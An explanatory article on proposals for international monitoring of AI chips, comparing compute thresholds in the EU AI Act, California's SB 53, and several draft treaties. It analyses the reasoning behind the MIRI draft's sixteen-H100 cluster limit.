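# International monitoring of AI compute and the case for a low hardware threshold

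## What would it mean to put AI compute under international monitoring?

International monitoring of AI compute is a proposed form of arms control. "AI compute" means the specialised chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, and the calculations they perform. States would declare the chips they use and let outsiders check what those chips are doing. The purpose is to let governments that distrust one another confirm that nobody is training an AI system they have all agreed not to train.

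No international regime for monitoring AI compute exists as of December 2026, but researchers have written several detailed designs for one, and the strictest would cover very small installations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would require inspections of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, data-centre chips made by the American company NVIDIA. A university department could own sixteen H100s, which the paper prices at about $500,000.

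### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what a neural network needs. The most common kind descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in earnest around 2010 to 2012, and AI systems have grown enormously since. Training a large model is too much work for one chip, so hundreds or thousands of chips share the job for weeks or months. To make this practical, a data-centre chip such as the H100 exchanges data with other chips much faster than a gaming GPU can. A set of chips in one place, or networked to work on one task, is called a cluster.

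During training, the chips run vast amounts of data through the model and keep adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. During inference, which comes afterwards, the weights stay fixed and the finished model answers a question or writes a program. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but people ask for so many answers that inference takes up most of the world's AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. The same chips can do both jobs, so a building full of busy chips is no evidence of a forbidden training run. The MIRI draft agreement would stop large new training runs but let people go on using existing models, so its inspectors would have to distinguish training from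 inference.

Proposals measure compute in two units with confusingly similar names. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run is the amount of computation that went into it. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. The relation is that of litres to litres per second. An H100 manages about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and analysts use that speed as a yardstick, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents". Time links the two units:

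total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Sixteen H100 chips have a combined top speed of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, but chips in a training run lose time waiting for data. Assuming they average half their top speed, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates, sixteen H100s would perform roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP a day. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Sixteen chips would need nearly sixteen years to do that much work, while two thousand chips at the same efficiency would need about 46 days.

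A treaty can limit the total FLOP of a training run or the size of a cluster. A cluster limit is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they have computed, while adding up the FLOP in a training run requires a record of what each chip did and for how long. But a cluster limit also covers chips that were never going to train anything large.

### Why chips, and not data, code or people

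AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, make the fullest case for choosing compute, and most later proposals borrow from it.

Part of the case for governing compute is that it matters so much to AI. The amount that went into notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Developers paid for this growth because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute increases. The rest of the case is that compute has four properties that make it unusually easy to govern.

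Compute is *detectable*, meaning that large-scale use of it is hard to hide. In an example from Sastry and colleagues, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sites that size need large buildings, permits and power connections. Detectability depends heavily on size, however. At the same power per chip, sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers.

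Compute is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two laboratories can use the same published algorithm at once, but not the full capacity of the same chip. Excludability has limits in practice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025.

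AI compute is *quantifiable*, because anyone with access can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a handful of companies control the critical steps in making the most advanced chips, so a regulator has few factories to watch.

The other ingredients do worse, in the judgement of Sastry and colleagues:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
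|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These are expert ratings, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are fairly plain. Data and code are very easy to copy, and governments usually can't recall a method once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. People's abilities are difficult to measure, since a scientist's citation count is a poor guide to what that scientist could build, and a free society has good reasons not to control where researchers work or what they think about.

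Most regulation concerns the harmful use of a product, but Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating the making of AI because a finished model is too hard to contain. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, thieves can steal the weights, and a developer can publish them for anyone to download. Training is the stage that leaves a large physical trace.

The argument is weaker for very low thresholds. Chips remain excludable and quantifiable down to a single unit, but smaller clusters are harder to detect, and there is less reason to presume they are doing anything dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale AI compute out of any controls, partly to protect privacy. They also concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that better algorithms will make it less reliable. The case for monitoring as few as sixteen chips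 can use much of their reasoning but needs further support from elsewhere.

### From chip logs to draft treaties

Tim Hwang drew attention to computing power as a lever on AI in 2018. The first worked-out plan for verifying rules about training came five years later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could show rivals that it was obeying limits on training without handing over its data or its models. (Chinchilla was a language model from the AI company DeepMind.)

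In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots on them match the declared transcripts. A large run uses so many chips that inspectors should catch it if their sample is big enough. The countries that produce chips track every one sold, so that nobody can build up a secret stock and hide it from inspectors.

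This idea was modeled on nuclear monitoring. The same types of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, depending on how long they run and how they are arranged. Since 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to confirm which purpose they serve. Shavit saw AI chips as a similar dual-use technology. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) later extended the comparison to institutions, proposing an international agency to monitor national AI rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" to stop advanced chips from spreading.

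Shavit's plan was meant to catch only large training runs. It deliberately excluded personal computers, and Shavit called the surveillance needed to police them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The plan could also unintentionally miss runs small enough to fit on AI chips that had already been sold. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of these chips, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments might never locate.

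*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed two limits on AI systems, one above which states would have to regulate them and a higher one above which states would ban them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveyed ways to give one state confidence that another is complying with an agreement. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority were years of research away from use, but that physical access to data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre and count the chips, for example, have less need for sophisticated monitoring hardware.

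In 2025 the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, issued a short brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, with a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect the UN's position. The board observed that nobody can yet verify much by looking inside an AI model, because the science of interpreting models is too immature. It recommended compute as one of the most promising places to check instead, for reasons that closely follow those of Sastry and colleagues. The board also reported that experts disagreed widely about whether verification features built into chips could work between rival states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible.

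Complete proposals appeared in the same year. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* treats hardware as a core tool of control because software spreads easily. The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 is a full treaty text with commentary. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training worldwide and verify the limits by monitoring chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar document. It describes many of its numerical limits as guesses.

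Governments have not taken up any of these. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and events since then have supported them, at least on the American side. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI before the UN General Assembly in September 2026 (Digital Journal, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). The United States and China did agree that same month on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026), but this falls far short of opening data centres to foreign inspectors. Even people who want such inspections are at an early stage in working them out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

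### The three jobs of a monitoring regime

The proposals differ in their limits and institutions, but they all face the same practical problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reduce it to the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. They compared eight proposals and, building on a division in the MIRI paper, sorted the measures into three groups by function.

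One job of the monitoring regime is to ensure that all new chips that could contribute to a violation end up in monitored facilities. That means tracking them from production to installation and blocking sales to anyone outside the agreement.

Monitoring would also mean finding the chips that are already outside the regime. Millions of AI chips exist, and most would be in private hands when any agreement began. Owners would declare most of their chips when their country joined, and inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to search for the rest. They would have to find every facility above the agreed size. How long the search lasted would depend on how well the regime tracked new chips. If tracking were perfect, one search when a state joined would be enough, because hidden sites could never restock, but the search would never end if smuggling continued on anything like its present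 scale.

The remaining job is to check that no declared facility uses its monitored chips for a prohibited workload. Cameras, resident inspectors, power meters and features inside the chips could all help. Koopmanschap and Barten think this can be done even if the subtler methods work poorly, because the chips are in known buildings and inspectors who are still unsure can have the power cut as a last resort.

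No such fallback exists for an undiscovered cluster. If the search fails, a regime monitors only the compute its members declare, however good its cameras are. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on supervising declared chips and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether states would accept the intrusion or what anyone would do about a detected violation.

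## Which thresholds have been proposed, and what would each require?

European Union law and two policy proposals all set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but they differ in what they require above it. If a company planned a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4, EU law would require it to notify a regulator and manage the model's risks. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence. *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban the run. How strict a rule is therefore depends as much on what it requires above the threshold as on the threshold itself.

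Thresholds also differ in what they measure. A training-run threshold, set in total FLOP, applies to developers only when they train a model. A hardware threshold is set by cluster size and applies to whoever owns the chips, even if they use them only to answer customers' questions or leave them idle. Existing laws rely mostly on training-run thresholds and require information and precautions. Only the proposals include bans or strict hardware limits.

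### Thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators presume that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative and includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider can argue in the same notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

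Since 2 August 2025, providers of systemic-risk models have had to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, as the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions explains. Providers of models above it must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers do not need permission to train a model at either threshold.

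California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, again including fine-tuning. Signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, it was the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it protects unreleased weights from theft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). PolicyRisk summarizes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk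 as a single incident likely to cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The United States briefly had national reporting thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a specialised model might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The order also set a hardware threshold, requiring companies to report any cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

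*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, defends setting legal thresholds near the frontier. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP when it appeared, and the article argues that general-purpose models of that size had not posed extreme risks. It recommends using compute as a filter to pick out models for closer study. Such a filter can be crude, because if it is set too low, regulators only read some unnecessary paperwork and developers of models found to be harmless can carry on. A threshold that triggers a ban would have to be much more accurate.

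### The international proposals

Draft international agreements have generally started regulating at lower thresholds than the laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that regulation would begin between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. The proposed restrictions also varied. Tolga Bilge's treaty proposal would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop AI above 10^23 FLOP and ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

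*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* proposes the lowest starting threshold. From 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty would ban developing, possessing or using a model. Read literally, this would force states to withdraw GPT-4 and every other model above that threshold. States would also have to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the treaty does not define "large".

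Newer proposals set numerical limits on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and the MIRI draft agreement. The lowest hardware limit comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in a review, the book suggests making it illegal to keep nine of the best GPUs of 2024 "in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority". The table converts every hardware limit to H100-equivalents, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. A dash means the proposal gives no figure.

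| Proposal | Training run regulated above (FLOP) | Training run banned above (FLOP) | Hardware regulated above (H100s) | Hardware banned above (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap treaty (2023) | 10^21 | 10^24 | — | — |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 (10^17 FLOP/s) | 10,000 (10^19 FLOP/s) |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^25 | 10^27 | 1,000 (10^18 FLOP/s) | 100,000 (10^20 FLOP/s) |
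| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | — | 10^25 | — | — |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 | — |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | — | — | 8 | — |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan would require licensing above their thresholds, while the MIRI draft and Yudkowsky and Soares's book would require monitoring. Even allowing for this difference, Aguirre would let someone run more than a hundred times as many chips as Yudkowsky and Soares would before any oversight applied. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review of the book.

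The eight-chip limit would allow someone to own nine chips, but only with monitoring. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the limit as "(say) eight" and puts the price of nine H100s at a minimum of $270,000. The supplement's treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, raises the limit to sixteen. A footnote there explains that the book had named eight as a clearly safe limit and that sixteen is "likely still safe for some time yet".

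In one respect, the MIRI draft is more permissive than plans with far higher thresholds. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre both set a limit on computing speed that nobody may exceed, but the MIRI draft's rules on clusters contain no such limit. Under those rules, a data centre with 200,000 H100s could stay open and privately owned as long as inspectors could confirm that it was doing only permitted work.

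The sixteen-chip limit also looks different beside the training limits that accompany it. Take the largest cluster that each plan would leave unlicensed or unmonitored, and run it continuously at half its top speed:

| Proposal | Largest unregulated cluster (H100s) | Time to reach the regulated training level | Time to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 6 years | 630 years |
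| Aguirre | 1,000 | 8 months | 63 years |
| MIRI draft agreement | 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years |

By this measure the MIRI limit is the loosest of the three. An owner could carry out a forbidden training run on unmonitored chips within a few years, while under the other plans this would take decades or centuries. The draft needs a very low hardware threshold partly because it bans training at such a low level. Scher and colleagues calculate even shorter times, about one week and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit.

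### The tiers of the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft treats training runs differently depending on their size. It counts an 8-bit operation in full, so a developer cannot stay under a limit by switching to less precise arithmetic. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban, would cost around a million dollars. At the same cost per FLOP, a run at the lowest threshold would cost about $10,000.

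Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model with **less than 10^22 FLOP** without reporting it or asking permission. They think models of this size have been harmless so far, and they chose the figure so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

**From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP** every run needs approval in advance. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, at a cost of perhaps $50,000. The process would go like this:

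1. Brazil reports the planned run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP.
2. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of who has seen what and safeguards against copying. They can refuse the run if they do not get enough access.
3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the training site, check that the code uses only methods on a whitelist. Both countries' inspectors must approve in writing, and either can withhold approval or demand changes.
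4. Training begins. The university may make small changes of kinds that the agency has approved beforehand, and it must report them.
5. The agency may monitor the run and ask for copies of the model, including the finished one. If the model shows worrying abilities, the agency can order a pause.

The whitelist exists because the agreement also restricts research into better AI algorithms. A new training method in a declared run would be evidence that someone had broken those restrictions.

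The approval rule gives the United States and China a veto over every medium-sized training run in every member state, including runs that cost less than a car. The milder version in the book's supplement assigns the decision to an international agency and allows the run to go ahead if the agency has not responded after 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline, but member states can appeal against excessive delays. Under the later MIRI text, a run that receives no response may not go ahead.

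New training runs **above 10^24 FLOP** would be banned. This threshold is a little below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and far below the largest runs, which had reached roughly 5 × 10^26 by late 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since developers have published the weights of many and no treaty could recall every copy.

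**A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP** applies to further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could take a powerful model from before the agreement and improve it with almost 10^24 FLOP of new training. The draft therefore classes any training of an older model as "post-training" (the term for work done after a model's main training run). It bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, both for older models and for those built under the agreement. Post-training runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP go through the approval process.

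The MIRI draft may leave a loophole because it sets its limits run by run, and its article on training does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. The EU, by contrast, adds up all the compute that goes into a model. Under the MIRI draft, a dozen post-training runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each would exceed 10^23 in total, yet none would need approval on its own. Negotiators could close the loophole by adopting a cumulative count, but inspectors would then need a history of each model as well as a record of each run.

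The draft also lets the agency create exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, but the United States and China can each veto them. An exempt project might be allowed to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or receive a presumption of approval in the middle tier. The Brazilian university might qualify for one. All the thresholds can also change. In an urgent case, the director can alter one immediately for 30 days, after which the change lapses unless both countries agree to keep it.

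### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The hardware provisions in the MIRI draft depend on its definition of a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips that belongs together and exceeds sixteen H100s in speed or memory.

The speed limit is 15,824 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is sixteen times the H100's rating of 989 trillion. The faster the chips, the fewer the limit allows. The draft also defines an AI chip broadly enough to include hardware made for other purposes that owners could adapt to AI, so a stack of powerful gaming GPUs could qualify.

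The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, or sixteen times the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Scher and colleagues added it to hinder illicit distributed training, in which a developer splits one job among many sites that are each too small to attract attention. Memory affects how large a model each site can handle. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would be a covered cluster even though their combined speed is well under the speed limit. The version in the book's supplement has no memory limit, so it would not cover those ten chips.

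Chips belong together if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.
- They are networked to work on a task together, at any speed and over any distance.

The first condition counts chips in the same place together, even if no cable joins them. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in one building, each with eight H100s. Two such servers hold sixteen chips, which is the most the allowance permits. If three university departments in the same building each bought one, they would jointly have a covered cluster, perhaps without knowing it. The last condition covers owners in different cities who link their chips over ordinary internet connections to train a model.

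Every covered cluster must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, whether or not anyone uses the cluster for training. The government must register the cluster and give 14 days' notice before any chips move, and the move needs the agency's approval. Broken chips count as working until the agency has certified their destruction. Owners keep their property, but those with small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

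Smaller sets of chips can stay where they are, undeclared. Their owners are not allowed to pool them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Someone with sixteen H100s at home could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, and would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting such a run. But no inspector would be watching those chips, so the agreement would depend on the owner to report the run.

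## Why set the hardware threshold as low as eight or sixteen chips?

A limit of a hundred or a thousand chips would affect fewer people and be easier to enforce than the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre chose those higher figures, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give no threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares want a very low limit because they think setting it too high would do incomparably more harm than setting it too low. The MIRI team agrees, but arrived at sixteen by more practical steps.

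### The argument from unequal errors

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in a few lines of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They admit that something would be lost if individuals could not own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. But a limit set lower than necessary would slow a few people's progress on interesting projects, while one set too high would mean that "everyone dies". They conclude that humanity should not bother to work out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to slam on the brakes.

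The argument is easier to test as a comparison of expected costs:

expected cost of a limit = burden of the limit + (probability of catastrophe under that limit × loss in a catastrophe)

The burden is whatever owners, researchers and inspectors give up because of the limit. A lower limit increases the burden and, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, reduces the probability of catastrophe. Tightening the limit is worthwhile when

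fall in probability × loss > extra burden

Suppose, for illustration, that a limit of sixteen chips would cost $10 billion more than a limit of a thousand. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Even counting only those lives, the stricter limit would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by three in a million. If it cost $1 trillion more, it would have to lower the probability by three in ten thousand.

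The case for a limit of sixteen chips rather than a thousand depends on how much more the lower limit would reduce the risk. That reduction may be far smaller than the total risk from AI. Someone could expect AI to kill everyone and still see no point in the sixteen-chip limit if they thought the fatal system would come from a data centre with 100,000 chips, because either limit would cover that data centre.

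The argument therefore works only if catastrophe is likely enough for a small reduction in its probability to matter. Danger must also grow with the scale of training, or a limit on chips would restrict the wrong thing. And it must be impossible to predict a model's abilities before training it, or regulators could set the limit at the largest safe size. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that an overly strict limit would do no serious harm, which some of their critics deny.

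### Why nobody can name a safe size

MIRI's researchers would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much computation goes into them. They settle for a limit on computation, measured in FLOP, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then a dangerous model may be impossible to contain. Al Ramiah and colleagues use compute to define their proposed ban for a similar reason, which is that tests of dangerous abilities can miss failures nobody has thought of. Regulators could still use the test results to adjust the compute limit over time.

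Developers have one forecasting tool, the "scaling laws" that relate a language model's prediction error to its training compute. A company can train several small models and extrapolate to a large one. But the error only measures how well the model predicts text, and MIRI points out that somebody still has to connect it to real abilities, such as doing AI research. Forecasters can try to predict test scores instead, but then they have to show that the tests reflect real work, which is notoriously difficult. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its limit of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with less, using the methods available when the agreement begins.

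These premises are in some tension, because compute has to predict danger well enough for a limit to help, but not well enough for anyone to calculate a safe amount. Both can be true, just as a doctor may be confident that larger doses of a new drug are more dangerous without knowing which dose would kill.

Researchers disagree about how well compute predicts danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has advantages as a measure because developers can estimate it before they build a model and outsiders may be able to verify it. But the report finds that compute has limited power to predict risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, and advises against using it alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain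 and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". For example, a model can become more capable without further training by spending more computation on each answer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers support compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would combine them with more direct measures of risk.

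Most of this criticism concerns thresholds in ordinary regulation, and it weakens the case for a low limit less than the case for a high one. If compute is a poor guide to danger, a fairly small training run might be dangerous, and a regulator watching only the largest runs would miss it. When people have to rely on a poor measure, they usually leave a wide safety margin, which here means a low limit. But the same unreliability makes it harder to be sure that training on sixteen chips is safe.

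### How the MIRI team arrived at sixteen

Scher and colleagues started from the training limits in their draft and asked how long someone with unmonitored chips would need to reach them. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, and supposed that the chips would average half their top speed. They call these assumptions "realistic but optimistic" for the person doing the training. The calculation runs:

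16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s = 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Eight chips would take about 15 days to reach the level at which training runs need approval and four years to reach the level at which they are banned, twice as long as sixteen chips. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes and adds the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Its prices use the cost per chip from the MIRI team's estimate of $500,000 for sixteen chips in 2025.

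| H100s | Price | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (further training banned) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (all training banned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $250,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 | $500,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| 64 | $2 million | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | $3 million | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

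Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run "somewhat impractical", and MIRI adds that it would be longer than any previous run and that somebody might notice it. They accept that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips. With eight chips, a run to 10^24 FLOP would take about as long as chips typically stay in use, which is only a few years.

The middle column is a problem for this reasoning. An owner of sixteen unmonitored chips could download a powerful existing model and, if it fit in the chips' memory, give it a prohibited amount of further training in ten weeks. In explaining its choice, the MIRI team discusses the two-year run but not this shorter one. For the shorter violation to take two years as well, the limit would have to be below two chips. Either the team is much less worried about illegal further training than about new training, or sixteen chips is too high a limit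 by its own standard.

Their other criteria have little to do with the danger of training. They wanted a limit that ordinary people would not break "by having a few old gaming consoles laying around", and very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement compares sixteen H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the limit would affect some academics even if it spared hobbyists.

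Scher and colleagues chose sixteen chips partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that even sixteen "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight. Arms-control negotiators have sometimes given it much more weight. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

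A threshold of sixteen chips is a compromise. Scher and colleagues call it "plausibly sufficient" to stop AI from advancing, provided that governments also restrict research into better algorithms. They think the agency running the agreement might later have to lower it to eight.

### Why not zero?

As Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the argument sets no lower limit. If nine chips might be dangerous and the owner of the ninth loses little by giving it up, the same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on down to the last chip. The argument would then justify inspecting every gaming computer, so it must be flawed or incomplete.

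A lower limit imposes a greater burden. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which makes sixteen H100s equivalent to roughly 50 to 160 home computers. A limit of one H100 could cover the computers in a small office. In a discussion below Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a contributor to the book's supplement thought it would be tolerable to ban the most powerful consumer GPUs if necessary, but very costly or impossible to ban laptops. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

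Research on less extreme dangers also suggests that the burden on ordinary computing grows quickly as the limit falls. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates the computation needed for several harmful campaigns that use small AI models, and compares it with the needs of ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and detecting spam. These needs overlap, so lowering compute limits far enough to stop the campaigns would significantly disrupt the ordinary work. The sixteen-chip limit is aimed at superintelligence, not these harms, but anyone who wanted to set it much lower would face the same problem.

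Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered going further and shutting down the world's AI chips and chip factories, which might lengthen "breakout time" to a decade or more. (Breakout time is the period between a state's decision to break an agreement and its success in building what was banned.) They decided to let the chips keep running so that people could go on using existing AI, and they concede that they may not have found the best balance between drawbacks and benefits. Their choice is reasonable, but it accepts some additional risk of extinction in return for ordinary benefits. Someone who values those benefits more highly, or thinks the additional risk is smaller, could use the same reasoning to justify a threshold of a hundred chips.

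Lowering the limit also stops helping at some point. One commenter on MIRI's thresholds thought it might be possible to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. No practical hardware limit would prevent that, and the commenter concluded that plans should not depend on one.

The choice between a limit of sixteen chips and a limit of a thousand matters only if the smallest dangerous training run is too large for sixteen chips but small enough for a thousand. On the MIRI team's assumptions, sixteen H100s running for a year would perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand would perform about 3 × 10^25. Someone who thought the danger point was equally likely to fall anywhere from 10^22 to 10^32 FLOP on a logarithmic scale would see an 18 percent chance that it lies between those two figures. The corresponding chance for lowering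 the limit from sixteen chips to eight is only 3 percent.

If we knew nothing, we would have a good reason to prefer a threshold of sixteen chips to one of a thousand, and a weaker reason to prefer eight to sixteen. But we do know something, because developers have already trained many models in this range.

### Sixteen chips or sixty-four?

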